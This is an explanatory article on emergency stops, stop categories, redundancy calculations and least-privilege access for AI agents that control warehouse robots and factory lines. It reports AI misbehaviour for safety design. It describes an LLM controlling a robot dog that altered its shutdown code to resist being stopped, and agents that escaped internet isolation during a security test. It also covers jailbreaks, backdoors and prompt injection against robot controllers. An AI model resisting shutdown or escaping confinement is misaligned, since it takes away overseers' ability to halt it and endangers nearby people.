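# Emergency stops and access limits for AI systems that control machines and critical systems

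## How an AI-controlled machine is built and where it can be stopped

Computers have run machines in factories, warehouses and utilities for decades, and for most of that time they followed programs written by engineers. Some operators now use an AI model to plan the work. A person states a goal in ordinary language, the model works out the steps, and other software and hardware carry them out. The model and the program that turns its output into actions together make up an AI agent. When those actions move a robot or open a valve, a mistake can injure someone. Many agents also have passwords to databases and business systems, so a mistake can expose or destroy private data.

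An agent that controls a machine needs two safeguards against these dangers, stops and access limits. A stop halts the machine or the agent. A well-protected machine has several stops that work independently, some beside it and some at a distance. An access limit restricts the commands an agent can issue, the accounts it can use and the personal data it can read. Stops come from machinery safety and access limits from computer security, fields that each have their own standards and vocabulary.

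Such agents are already at work in warehouses. Amazon has upgraded its Proteus robot so that people can direct it in plain language (Dent, 2026, *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous*). The robotics company Nomagic runs its own AI model on robots in live warehouses and claims that the model halved how often a person had to step in because of the robot (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*).

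### From the model to the motor

Suppose a supervisor types "bring the bins for the next order to packing station six" to a wheeled robot that fetches bins of stock. The model, the program that executes the model's requests, the motion controller, the motor drive and the motor must each act before a wheel turns. An operator can interrupt this sequence at any of them.

The model here is a large language model (LLM). It reads the sentence along with whatever the program supplies about stock and robot positions, and it produces text, typically a structured request that names an operation and its details, such as "send robot 12 to aisle 7". At this stage, before anything has moved, the operator can stop new requests by no longer calling the model. The company that hosts the model can also stop them by refusing to answer.

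The program receives the request and carries it out, in this case by logging in to the warehouse's fleet system and submitting a transport job. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick and colleagues, 2026) calls this stage the translation module because it converts a plan into commands that the hardware can execute. The operator can shut the program down, cancel its login, or add a gate that rejects dangerous requests before they reach it. Obi and Vishnunandan built such a gate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026). It extracts safety-relevant properties from a plain-language command, then applies a fixed rule to authorize or reject the command. For each command it authorizes, it also writes down conditions that must hold during the task and conditions that abort the task. They report that, across 230 benchmark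 tasks, 30 simulated scenes and trials on real robots, the gate sharply cut the acceptance of defective commands while still passing most harmless ones. The rule itself is predictable, but the gate can still let a bad command through if it misreads the language when extracting those properties.

Next, the motion controller turns "go to aisle 7" into a path and the path into a target speed for each wheel, which it corrects many times a second from sensor readings. An LLM cannot reliably respond that fast. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) gives this as a reason for the usual division of labour, in which the model picks skills such as "navigate" or "place" and specialized controllers execute them within force limits and workspace boundaries that the model's output cannot override. Some designs limit the model to a few commands. The mobile robot in *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*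 (2025) accepts only three: move a distance in millimetres, turn by an angle, and stop. *LLM-Based Agentic Exploration for Robot Navigation & Manipulation with Skill Orchestration* (2026), which uses a simulated shopping mall, restricts the model to one direction and one store action at a time and leaves safety and motion to local, deterministic software. An operator can stop the machine at the motion controller by cancelling the job or setting the permitted speed to zero. A watchdog timer can also force a stop if an expected signal from the program fails to arrive.

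The motor drive is a set of fast electronic switches that feed current from the battery into the motor's windings. A safety controller can block those switches, and the motor then produces no torque, whatever speed the motion controller commands. The safety controller is a relay or computer separate from the one that runs the job. It performs only safety functions, which are actions that limit risk with a stated reliability, such as stopping the robot when a gate opens. *Why Industrial Operators Need Open Platform Ecosystems For AI-Driven Robotics*, published in Automation World, describes the same division, in which the AI identifies the task, the controller produces the movement, and a separate safety system determines whether the robot may move and within what limits.

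The last place to stop the machine is the motor's power supply. A contactor, a heavy-duty switch, can disconnect the battery from the drive. When the current that keeps a spring-loaded brake open stops, the spring pushes the brake shut, which can hold the wheel.

Sensors also observe the result of each action, and the program passes that result back to the model. Huang and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop that lets the planner detect failures and correct its plan. If the robot is stopped at the wheel, the model may therefore receive only a report of a failed job, and its next request may be to send another robot.

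### Output, action and credentials

Anthropic states in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request, other code runs the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model can then make another request, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program ends the cycle. OpenAI likewise tells developers in *Function calling* that when one of its models calls a function, their application must execute it and return the result.

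The program can act because it holds a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets its holder use an account or service. The legal scholar Oren Perez illustrates this with an email in *The Law of Stop* (2026). A model that "sends" an email only produces a request, and the message leaves when the program that holds the mail account executes it. Perez says the same of a model whose output resists its own shutdown. That output has no effect unless the program executes it, and because the program is conventional software, conventional measures stop it, such as revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection.

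This holds, with two complications. First, the program may belong to more than one firm. Anthropic runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, so an operator who shuts down the local program has not shut down every place where code runs. Second, some robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into numbers that specify movements. A controller must still execute those movements, but a gate that inspects readable commands has much less to inspect.

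Revoking a credential, which means cancelling it so that it no longer works, and cutting the motor's power are both stops, but they act at different points and leave different things running. If the operator revokes the agent's credential while robot 12 is rolling, the robot may well finish its trip, because the motion controller already has the destination. *AI's kill switch* (Gulf News) raises the same problem with payments, where stopping an agent may not cancel an instruction that has already reached another system. If the operator instead cuts the motor's power, robot 12 halts, but the agent can still assign jobs to robot 13 or edit the stock records. A full halt needs both. The robot also needs a planned response to losing its permission mid-task, and *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) argues that automation teams must define approved exit states in advance so that withdrawing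 a robot's authorization triggers the correct response.

### Kinds of stop and the state they lead to

A safe state is the condition in which a machine or plant does least harm. For the wheeled robot on a level floor, that means standing still with the brake on and no power to the motor. A robot holding a heavy load overhead may need power to keep holding it. A chemical plant may need an ordered shutdown because, as Perez explains, an abrupt halt can release the heat and pressure that the running process controls. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can come to a halt "in a safe state". As Perez points out, the Act never defines the term, so someone has to define it for each machine.

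An ordinary process stop ends or pauses the job. The supervisor presses "pause", or the model chooses the stop command from its short list, and the robot slows down on its usual curve. The command travels through the same program and controller that run the job, so if either has frozen, the robot keeps going.

A protective stop is automatic. When a laser scanner on the robot detects a leg in its path, the safety controller halts the wheels. Once the path is clear, the robot can usually resume its task.

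An emergency stop is a control that a person uses to halt a machine when there is danger, and it stays engaged until someone deliberately resets it. Perez quotes the international standard for the device, ISO 13850, as requiring that a single human action start it and that it "override all other functions". Engineers distinguish several categories of stop by when the power goes off. Perez notes that escalators slow gently for routine stops so that riders keep their footing, whereas the emergency stop takes effect at once and can injure people if someone presses it needlessly.

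The drive, the motion controller and the safety controller belong to operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The AI agent usually runs outside OT, on an office network or in a distant data centre, and connects to it from there. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is guidance on that connection from nine security agencies in the United States, Australia and allied countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The risks it lists include models of a process that drift away from the real process over time, and AI that bypasses safety procedures.

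The central principle for limiting access is least privilege, which means giving a user or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The bin-fetching agent needs to read stock locations and submit transport jobs, but it doesn't need to change the robots' speed limits, switch off a scanner or open the personnel files. A credential that covers only the needed operations enforces part of this restriction. A sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits the files, programs and networks a process can reach, enforces more of it.

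### Four causes of harm

A robot can become dangerous because a part breaks, the AI makes a mistake, an intruder takes control, or the AI resists being stopped. Stops and access limits work better against some of these causes than others.

| Cause | What a stop does | What an access limit does |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | Removes torque or power, provided that the stop does not depend on the broken part | Very little |
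| Mistake by the AI | Halts the robot when a scanner or a person detects the danger | Rules out the worst commands in advance |
| Intruder | Halts the robot, provided that the intruder cannot reach the stop | Confines the intruder to what the agent could do |
| Agent that works against being stopped | Halts the robot, provided that the agent cannot alter the stop | Keeps the stop's code and settings away from the agent |

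Emergency stops have always had to handle hardware faults. If a fault in the motion controller leaves a wheel running at full speed, limiting the agent's permissions will not stop it. The emergency stop has to cut power to the motor through a path that bypasses the faulty part.

Mistakes by the AI are harder to recognize because every component works. In *From Language to Action* (2026), an LLM-based agent controlled a mobile robot with an arm in a simulated household. It completed structured tasks, but it sometimes reported success that had not occurred and failed to follow sequences of instructions. Huang and colleagues review experiments in which rewording a command without changing its meaning could change how a robot behaved. They also stress that the danger of a command depends on the situation. "Move forward" is harmless in an empty aisle but catastrophic if a person is in the way.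 Because any list of permitted commands has to include "move forward", the scanner and its protective stop must guard against dangers that the list cannot rule out.

An attacker can misuse a robot through its AI model without breaking into the robot itself. Huang and colleagues survey several such attacks, including jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, backdoors that someone plants during training, and prompt injection, in which an agent reads planted text and treats it as an instruction. Jailbreaking a robot is harder than jailbreaking a chatbot because the model must produce commands that the robot can execute, and many attempts fail because the model invents functions that do not exist. But Huang and colleagues also describe models that refuse a harmful order in words while still generating the executable commands for it, which a program that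 checked only for a verbal refusal would miss. In a scenario that they consider highly realistic, the attacker knows which model the robot uses but cannot reach its motor controllers or hardware safety filters. A stop at the drive still works against that attacker. It may not work against one who can reach the safety hardware. Perez recounts that investigators in 2017 found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant that targeted the safety controllers themselves.

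The evidence on agents that resist being stopped is newer and more disputed. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, an LLM controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown after seeing a person press the shutdown button. It did so in 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined an earlier, software-only Palisade test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and concluded that the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the instructions gave shutdown priority. But in the robot simulations, explicit instructions reduced the resistance and did not eliminate it.

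There is little evidence from outside the laboratory of AI systems resisting a stop. Perez found only two cases among 1,213 reported AI incidents, and one of them, a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, is weak evidence of deliberate resistance. The database includes only incidents that people reported, so it may miss others. *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, describes a related incident from July 2026. During a security test, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Escaping confinement is different from defying a stop button, but both depend on the agent reaching something it should not.

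For the designer, how a model was able to interfere with a shutdown matters more than why it did. In the robot-dog trials, the model could interfere because it could modify the code that handled the shutdown. Least privilege would have denied it that access, and a button wired to the drive would have stopped the robot without relying on that code.

### Why a stop and an access limit belong together

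A stop ends harm in progress, but it always comes late because a person or a sensor has to notice the trouble first. An access limit restricts how much harm can happen before anyone reacts. If the wheeled robot is moving at speed v, and braking begins after a delay t with a steady deceleration a, it travels vt + v²/2a before it stops. Suppose it moves at 1.5 metres per second, a bystander needs two seconds to see the problem and press the button, and the brakes slow the robot by 1.5 metres per second every second. The robot travels 3.75 metres before stopping. If the motion controller limits speed to 0.3 metres per second, the robot stops within 0.63 metres with the same bystander and brakes. The stop is still necessary because the speed limit alone would not halt the robot, and a heavy robot moving at 0.3 metres per second can still crush someone against a rack.

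A delay does more harm when an agent is sending out data, because the data can't be recovered. If an agent copies 500 customer records a second to an outside address and somebody revokes its credential after a minute, it will already have sent 30,000. Had the credential given access only to the order the agent was handling, it would have exposed one customer. Perez notes more generally that no interruption, wherever it takes effect, undoes the messages an agent has sent or the records it has changed.

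OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, ranks "excessive agency", meaning more permission or autonomy than the task requires, among the leading risks of applications built on LLMs. It recommends narrow permissions and human approval before consequential actions, but Perez observes that neither halts a system that is already running. Homeland Security Newswire argues that an organization should not give an agent access to its systems until a drill has shown that the agent, once told to stand down, stops all activity and can no longer reach them.

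## The emergency stop on the machine and across a factory

An emergency stop wired into a machine works without the AI model, the program that executes the model's requests, or any network. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the standard for this function in *Safety of machinery* (2015), usually called ISO 13850. It applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. For the electrical side, it refers designers to IEC 60204-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. ISO confirmed the 2015 edition in December 2020, began another review in October 2025, and has not replaced it so far. The British Standards Institution listed ISO 13850 as "Current, Under Review" in August 2026.

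### From the button to the brake

Suppose a worker hits the red button on the side of the wheeled robot that fetches bins. The button has two normally closed contacts behind it, which conduct electricity until someone presses the button. Each contact is in its own loop of wire, and the safety controller sends a small current around both loops. Pressing the button forces both contacts open, which stops the current, and the safety controller detects the loss of signal.

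The safety controller then switches off two outputs. The first is the signal that lets the motor drive produce torque. Without it, the drive's electronic switches receive no firing pulses. Engineers call this function safe torque off. The second output powers the coil that holds the spring-loaded brake open, so the brake closes when the power is cut.

Safe torque off does not depend on the motion controller, and once it is active, no request from the agent can restore the torque. Dangerous voltage remains inside the drive, so an electrician must disconnect the supply before opening the drive.

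On older machines, an ordinary pushbutton cut the power to a single master control relay, according to the trade magazine article *The fine art of the emergency stop* (Control Design, 2024). The stop failed if the button's contact block had fallen off or if the relay stuck closed. In the late 1980s, safety relays began to replace this arrangement. They use two sets of contacts in the button and two relays to cut the power, so one stuck contact no longer keeps the machine running. How much reliability this duplication adds depends on how often the parts fail and on what can disable both sets of parts at once.

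A broken wire also stops the machine, because the circuit needs current to keep the machine running. If a forklift tears the cable, the safety controller cannot distinguish the damage from a press of the button, so it stops the machine either way. If pressing the button instead closed a contact to send a stop signal, a broken wire would go unnoticed until somebody needed the button. The safer design does occasionally stop the machine needlessly.

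A short circuit is more dangerous than a break. If a crushed cable lets the return wire touch the 24-volt supply, current keeps arriving after the contact has opened. The safety controller uses test pulses to find this fault. It very briefly interrupts the current in each loop, at different moments for the two loops, and checks that the interruption arrives at the other end. If current still arrives, it must be coming from somewhere else, and the controller stops the machine. Control Design's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety* (2025) describes the pulses as continuous monitoring to make sure the device will work when someone uses it.

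The monitoring signal alone cannot detect that a contact block has dropped off the back of the button, although the magazine's 2024 article credits it with doing so. The detached block's contact stays closed, so the signal's pulses still pass through it, and pressing the button no longer opens it. Some manufacturers therefore add another contact that opens when the block comes loose. Pressing the button on a schedule to check that both loops open also finds the fault.

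### Why releasing the button must not restart the machine

A modern emergency stop button latches when pressed, and somebody has to twist or pull it to reset it. Until then, under ISO 13850, no start command may take effect on the operations that the button stopped. An AI agent that repeatedly resubmits the same transport job therefore can't make the machine move.

Releasing the emergency stop button must not restart the machine. It only allows a restart, which requires a separate start command. The person who twists the button to release it may not see a colleague crouching behind the robot, and the separate command gives them time to look. The operating instructions must also tell users to inspect the machine before releasing the button.

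Control Design's 2025 article describes a contractor getting this wrong on an underground drilling machine. The contractor had programmed the output for a large hydraulic motor as "retentive", so the control software kept the motor's on-command when power was lost. When power returned after an emergency stop, the motor started without any action by the operator, and a hydraulic hose flexed and struck him. He was standing where nobody should have been with the pump on, but he had no reason to expect it to be on.

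An AI agent could recreate this fault at a higher level. If the fleet system keeps a job in its queue throughout the stop, the first start command after the reset may send the robot to do a job that everyone has forgotten. The program can avoid this by discarding pending movement commands at every emergency stop and making the agent plan again from the machines' actual positions.

Pressing the emergency stop does not make it safe to work inside the machine. A note in ISO 13850 says that designers cannot count the emergency stop as protection against unexpected start-up. Before reaching into a gearbox, a technician should disconnect the energy supply and lock the switch.

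### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

The three stop categories differ in whether and when the motors lose power. IEC 60204-1 and NFPA 79, the American standard for industrial machinery, define them the same way.

| Category | What happens | A machine it suits | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and friction or a mechanical brake stops the machine | A small conveyor that halts almost immediately by itself | Yes |
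| 1 | The drive brakes the machine, and then the power goes off | A high-speed printing press | Yes |
| 2 | The drive brakes the machine, and the power stays on | A machine tool that an operator wants to move on in small steps | No |

Heavy or fast machines tend to need category 1. The magazine Control Design, in its guide to the categories, gives the example of a cold mill, which rolls metal sheet under high tension. If the power goes off before the tension is released, the sheet may break. A category 1 stop releases the tension gradually, then removes the power. The magazine recommends category 0 for a fire. Category 2 suits ordinary pauses, for instance on a hydraulic machine whose oil has to keep circulating.

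ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1 allow only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, and the designer chooses between them by assessing the risks. After a category 2 stop, the motor still has power, so a fault in the drive could move the machine while someone's hand is in it.

Control Design's guide to the categories treats category 1, a controlled stop, as a normal emergency stop, but its 2024 article says that an emergency stop is never a controlled one. The standards support the guide, and so does a calculation of stopping distance. A robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes under power at 5 m/s² needs 0.225 metres to stop. If it has no mechanical brake and the power is cut sooner, it rolls to a halt at 0.5 m/s² and needs 2.25 metres, ten times as far. The European Union's Machinery Directive, which In Compliance magazine quotes, states the aim as stopping the hazardous process "as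 quickly as possible, without creating additional risks".

Category 1 has a weakness because it relies on the ordinary drive to brake. The safety controller therefore starts a timer when someone presses the button and removes the torque when the time runs out, whether or not the machine has slowed. The robot above needs 0.3 seconds to brake, so a designer might set the timer to 0.5 seconds. If the drive holds its speed instead of braking, the robot travels 0.75 metres before it loses torque and its spring brake begins to act. Some safety controllers also monitor the braking and cut the torque early if the speed does not fall as planned.

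Some equipment has to keep its power in either category. ISO 13850 mentions magnetic chucks, which hold a workpiece in place. If the emergency stop switched off the chuck while the workpiece was still turning, the machine could throw the workpiece across the room.

### The three-position enabling switch

A technician teaching a robot a new movement often has to stand inside the fence while the arm moves. The technician carries a pendant, a handheld control panel with an enabling switch. The robot can move only while the technician holds this switch in its middle position.

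Earlier switches had only two positions, on and off, and stopped the robot when the technician let go. Fryman (2002), in *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy*, reports studies and anecdotal evidence that many people grip harder when frightened. A three-position switch stops the robot either way. In the design Fryman describes, a light spring pushes the switch back to "off" when the hand opens, and a much stronger spring gives way when the hand clenches, letting the switch move to a second "off" position. After a clench, the technician has to release the switch completely before it will enable movement again. Otherwise the robot would start as the hand relaxed and the switch passed back through the middle "on" position.

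Fryman gives an example of why even a trained person may need this protection. When two or more of a robot's joints line up, a condition called singularity, the arm can swing quickly through several joints while the tool at its tip stays still. A technician who watches only the tool gets no warning. An AI planner adds uncertainty because it may generate a path the technician has never seen. Fryman calls the pendant the technician's "single point of control", meaning that no other source can command the robot while the technician is in the cell. If an AI agent runs the cell, its commands should have no effect until the technician has left and handed control back.

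### Stopping distance with and without a person

A bystander's reaction time usually matters far more than the quality of the brakes. Take the bin-fetching robot at 1.5 metres per second, with a laser scanner that detects a person ahead. The scanner, the safety controller and the drive together need 0.1 seconds to respond, and the robot then brakes at 5 m/s². With the formula vt + v²/2a, the stopping distance is:

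1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² / (2 × 5) = 0.15 + 0.225 = 0.375 metres

If a bystander takes one second to notice the danger and press the button, the robot travels another 1.5 metres at full speed. The total is then 1.875 metres, five times the distance without that delay. Brakes twice as strong would shorten it by only 0.11 metres.

One second is also optimistic, since it assumes that somebody is watching with a hand near the button. There may be nobody watching in a warehouse that runs overnight. The scanner must detect people more than 0.375 metres away, because the person moves too. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot takes to respond and brake. The scanner must therefore trigger at a distance of at least 1.02 metres, plus a margin for error.

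ISO 13850 classifies the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure, which designers may not use in place of safeguards. Fryman argues that an automatic stop needs a more reliable circuit than an emergency stop button does. A person who presses the button has already noticed the danger, but someone who relies on a scanner to stop the machine may not know about the danger or that the scanner has failed.

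Fryman also warns against sending every stop through the emergency circuit. An emergency stop halts everything and requires a manual reset, so workers who trip it each time they clear a jam come to see it as an obstacle and look for ways around it. The 1999 American robot standard therefore required a separate circuit for safety stops, which can halt a small group of machines and let them resume more easily. The standard also called for an adjustable mechanical stop on the robot's axis of greatest movement, and for limiting devices on the next two. These work outside the robot's program, so a steel block, for example, limits the arm's reach whatever commands an AI model sends.

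The button is still needed for dangers that no sensor detects. A worker may smell burning, see a rack begin to lean, or notice that the agent is sending robots into an aisle where a repair crew is about to start.

### Which machines one button stops

A person who presses an emergency stop in a factory also needs it to stop the right machines. The machinery that one device stops is its span of control. Under ISO 13850, the span normally covers the whole machine, but a designer may divide it where stopping all the linked machinery would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. A span can cover part of a machine, one robot, a cell with several machines, or a whole line. Spans may overlap.

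If an emergency stop's span of control is too small, a neighbouring robot may keep moving in the space where someone is trapped. If it is too large, one press may stop machines that were safer running, and workers who know what a stopped line costs may hesitate. To prevent this hesitation, ISO 13850 requires designers to arrange the stop so that nobody has to consider its effects before pressing it. Designers must therefore work out those effects beforehand, taking into account what a person can see from each button, which hazards that person can recognize by sight, sound or smell, and what hazards exist in adjacent areas.

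Where a plant has several spans, each one must be clearly defined and identifiable at its button, preferably by a pictogram or by the button's position. Workers must also be able to connect the button easily with the hazard. *Collaborative Cyborg Backpack Platform (CoBorg) Standards Presentation*, by D'Ascoli, Lord-Fonda and colleagues, summarizes the standard's physical requirements. Every operator station needs a stop within direct reach, between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The device must be red, if possible on a yellow background. Both should be free of text and symbols, so a pictogram that shows the span must go beside them. The device can also be a bar, a pedal or a rope. A rope along a conveyor puts the stop within reach at any point. For a robot worn as a backpack, D'Ascoli and colleagues replaced an awkward button with the red pull cord from a treadmill.

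When one machine stops, the machines next to it can keep running, finish their current cycle and wait, or stop too. ISO 11161, the standard for linked machinery, addresses these choices. The published edition dates from 2007. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is a draft of its replacement, and in June 2026 ISO still listed the final draft as awaiting approval, so details may change. The draft treats a group of machines coordinated by shared controls as "a whole new and different machine". For example, a press and a robot can each be safe alone, but if the robot is close enough to load the press, the two can crush somebody between them. The integrator, the firm or person who assembles the system, must therefore assess the combination.

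The draft suggests that the integrator begin with the floor plan and use it to identify task zones, where people do particular jobs, and control zones, the parts of the system that the controls coordinate as a unit. The integrator can then fit spans of control to both. The draft also recommends short interruptions and prompt restarts for frequent jobs such as cleaning, so that workers have less reason to bypass the safeguards, a concern Fryman also raises.

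The draft applies again whenever a modification gives an existing system a new function or capability. Replacing a line's fixed schedule with an AI agent that can reroute work would plausibly count, and the integrator would then have to reassess the risks. The draft also defines local control as control from a unit within direct sight of the machinery it affects. Views through mirrors or cameras do not count as direct sight, so an agent in a data centre cannot be in local control.

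### A line with three cells

An example is a factory line that makes aluminium frames. In cell A, a saw inside a closed housing cuts the parts and drops them onto a conveyor. In cell B, a robot arm reaches over the conveyor, picks up the parts, welds a frame and puts it on a rack. In cell C, a second robot takes frames from the other side of the rack and stacks them on pallets, which wheeled robots carry away. A partition at the rack keeps each arm out of the other's cell. An AI agent schedules all three cells.

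| Button | What it stops at once | What the neighbours do |
|---|---|---|
| At the saw | Saw and conveyor | Cell B finishes its frame and waits |
| At the conveyor or the welding robot | Conveyor and welding robot | The saw finishes its cut and waits; cell C uses up the frames on the rack |
| In cell C | Stacking robot and any wheeled robots in the cell | Cell B continues until the rack is full; other wheeled robots stay out |
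| At either end of the line | Everything | Nothing is left running |

The emergency stop button at the conveyor has to stop the welding robot as well as the conveyor, because the robot's arm could otherwise come down on a worker clearing a jam when it fetches the next part. The button doesn't have to stop the saw, because the saw's housing keeps hands away from the blade.

The conveyor belongs to several spans. It may run only if the saw button, the conveyor button, the welding robot's button and both line buttons are all released. If two workers have pressed different buttons, releasing one must not allow the conveyor to run while the other worker still has an arm in it.

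If cell C stops, cell B doesn't have to stop immediately. Suppose the rack holds six frames, is empty when cell C stops, and receives a frame every 20 seconds. Cell B can continue for two minutes and must then pause. The agent can schedule that pause because, if it fails to, frames pile up against a full rack but nobody gets hurt with the partition in place. The agent could not safely be responsible for stopping the welding arm when someone presses the conveyor button. The other entries in the table can be settled by asking whether anyone would be in danger if the neighbour ignored the request to wait. If so, the neighbour belongs in the span, and the safety controller has to stop it.

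The wheeled robots complicate cell C because an agent that receives a report of a blocked cell may well send another robot to collect the waiting pallets. The safety controller has to keep that robot out whatever the agent orders. Since the robot has no cable, either the signal must travel by radio or the robot must detect the boundary itself. Whoever resets cell C should be able to see all of it, since a worker may still be standing behind a pallet.

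### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), deals with the robot itself, and Part 2 with the robot's application and the cell around it. In early 2025, both parts got their first new editions since 2011. Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. The United States adopted both as R15.06-2025 that October.

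Nelson Shea (2025) reports in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the new Part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, whereas the old one required just a few. She led the international group responsible for the standard and works for the robot maker Universal Robots. She says much of the revision states outright what a careful reader could already infer from the 2011 text, but every manufacturer still has gaps to close. For a robot mounted on a moving base, the manufacturer must now explain how to apply the robot's speed limit to the combined movement, since an arm within its own limit can still move too fast if the base is moving as well.

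Part 1 also sorts robots into two classes by mass, force and speed. *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), by the safety component maker IDEC, explains that the slower, weaker robots of Class I face lighter requirements than those of Class II, which includes most industrial robots. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, by KEBA, another supplier, reports that the revision no longer requires two-channel safety circuits if the probability of a dangerous failure is low enough.

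IDEC lists a new clause in Part 2 on local control, remote control and the single point of control. Fryman had described the single point of control for a technician with a pendant. In a cell that an AI agent operates remotely, the same principle requires that a person at the machine can take control and that the agent cannot take it back.

Both parts now cover cybersecurity. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, Part 1 covers it only where it affects the robot's safety. That would include an intruder raising the robot's speed limit, but not one copying production data. ANSI's list of the main changes contains nothing specific to AI models, so the general rules on control and unauthorized access apply to an agent that sends commands to a robot.

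The revision leaves gaps that matter for AI-controlled machines. Part 1 does not apply to robots built before it was published, to service robots in places open to the public, or to the driving of a mobile platform that carries a robot arm. For the bin-fetching robot, designers have to use ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 to remain valid until about spring 2027, so manufacturers would have until then to comply with the new one.

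She also explains that the requirements in Part 2 apply to whoever does the integration work. Many factories buy a robot and its equipment separately, put the cell together themselves and wrongly assume that the rules for integrators do not cover them. A factory that connects its own AI planner to a robot cell should expect the requirements to apply to it too.

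## How much redundant stops add, and what defeats them

The 2025 robot standard now sometimes permits a single safety circuit. A designer who wants to use one has to calculate how much a second circuit would add to safety, which depends mostly on what the two circuits would share. The same calculation applies to a robot that people can stop with a red button, a radio handset or an app.

### One, two or three channels

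A channel is a complete path that can stop the machine by itself, from the button or sensor through the safety controller to the part that cuts the torque. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (2015) defines an "M-out-of-N" system as one that works as long as at least M of its N channels work. A single channel is 1oo1 ("one out of one"). In a 1oo2 arrangement, either of two channels can stop the machine. In a 2oo3 arrangement, at least two of the three channels must act to stop it.

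These arrangements balance missed stops against false ones. Two contactors in series in a motor's supply form a 1oo2 arrangement. If one welds shut, the other can still cut the current, but if either opens by mistake, the machine stops unnecessarily. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, shows that a 1oo2 pair has twice as many false stops as a single channel. A 2oo3 arrangement tolerates one fault of either kind, because two working sensors outvote a third that has gone dead or raises a false alarm.

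Suppose a warehouse has 100 robots, and each channel causes a false stop once every 100,000 hours. With one channel per robot, the warehouse has about nine false stops a year, and with 1oo2 it has about eighteen. With 2oo3, it has about one every two years if 5% of false alarms come from a cause that affects all three channels and a technician repairs each fault within eight hours.

False stops also make a machine less safe. They tempt operators to bypass the safeguard, and Fryman gave the same warning about overused emergency stops. Ye points out that every restart is another opportunity for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand add, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, that repeated shutdowns and restarts stress equipment.

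Voting suits sensors better than buttons, because one person's action has to be enough for an emergency stop. A software developer could accidentally require two parts to agree by making an app wait for a server to confirm the command before stopping the robot. The app and the server must then both work for the robot to stop. This 2oo2 arrangement misses about twice as many stops as a single channel when the two parts are equally reliable.

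### The formulas

The usual measure of missed stops is the average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a stop will not work when somebody needs it. It depends on the rate λ of dangerous failures that nobody notices, the time T between tests, and β, the share of those failures that disable all the channels together. Such an event is a common-cause failure. For identical channels that a technician tests at the same time, the simplified formulas are:

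1oo1: λT/2

1oo2: ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

2oo3: ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the parts of these formulas by averaging over the test interval. A single channel has a probability of about λT of failing between two tests. The failure is equally likely at any point in the interval, so a failed channel stays dead for half the interval on average, which gives λT/2. With two independent channels, the probability that both are dead at time t is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. A 2oo3 arrangement fails if any two of its three channels fail, and there are three such pairs, so the result is three times as large. A common cause acts like one extra component with failure rate βλ that every channel needs.

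The formulas assume that λT is small, that failures occur at a constant rate, and that each test finds every fault and leaves the equipment as good as new.

With a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour (one failure in about 114 years), a test every 8,760 hours (one year) and β at 5%, a single channel fails on 4.4 × 10⁻³ of demands, 1oo2 on 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 2oo3 on 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. A stop with a second channel (1oo2) therefore fails about 18 times less often than one with a single channel. Without common causes, 1oo2 would fail on only 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ of demands, about 170 times less often than a single channel. About 90% of the pair's remaining failures come from the 5% of faults that the channels share.

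The table shows the number of missed stops per million demands for different values of β, with the same failure rate and yearly tests.

| Arrangement | β = 0 | β = 1% | β = 5% | β = 10% | β = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | 4,380 | 4,380 | 4,380 | 4,380 | 4,380 |
| 1oo2 | 26 | 69 | 242 | 459 | 892 |
| 2oo3 | 77 | 119 | 288 | 500 | 925 |

Adding a third identical channel hardly helps. With β at 5%, a 1oo3 arrangement misses 219 stops per million, compared with 242 for 1oo2. The 1oo3 figure is slightly too pessimistic because the simple model assumes that every common cause disables all three channels. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore multiply the shared term for 1oo3 by a correction factor in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*.

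The simple model underestimates how often 2oo3 fails, because a common cause that disables only two of the three channels defeats the stop. *Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) doubles the shared term, which raises the figure at β = 5% from 288 to about 510 per million. On that estimate, 2oo3 misses about twice as many stops as 1oo2, and its only advantage is fewer false stops.

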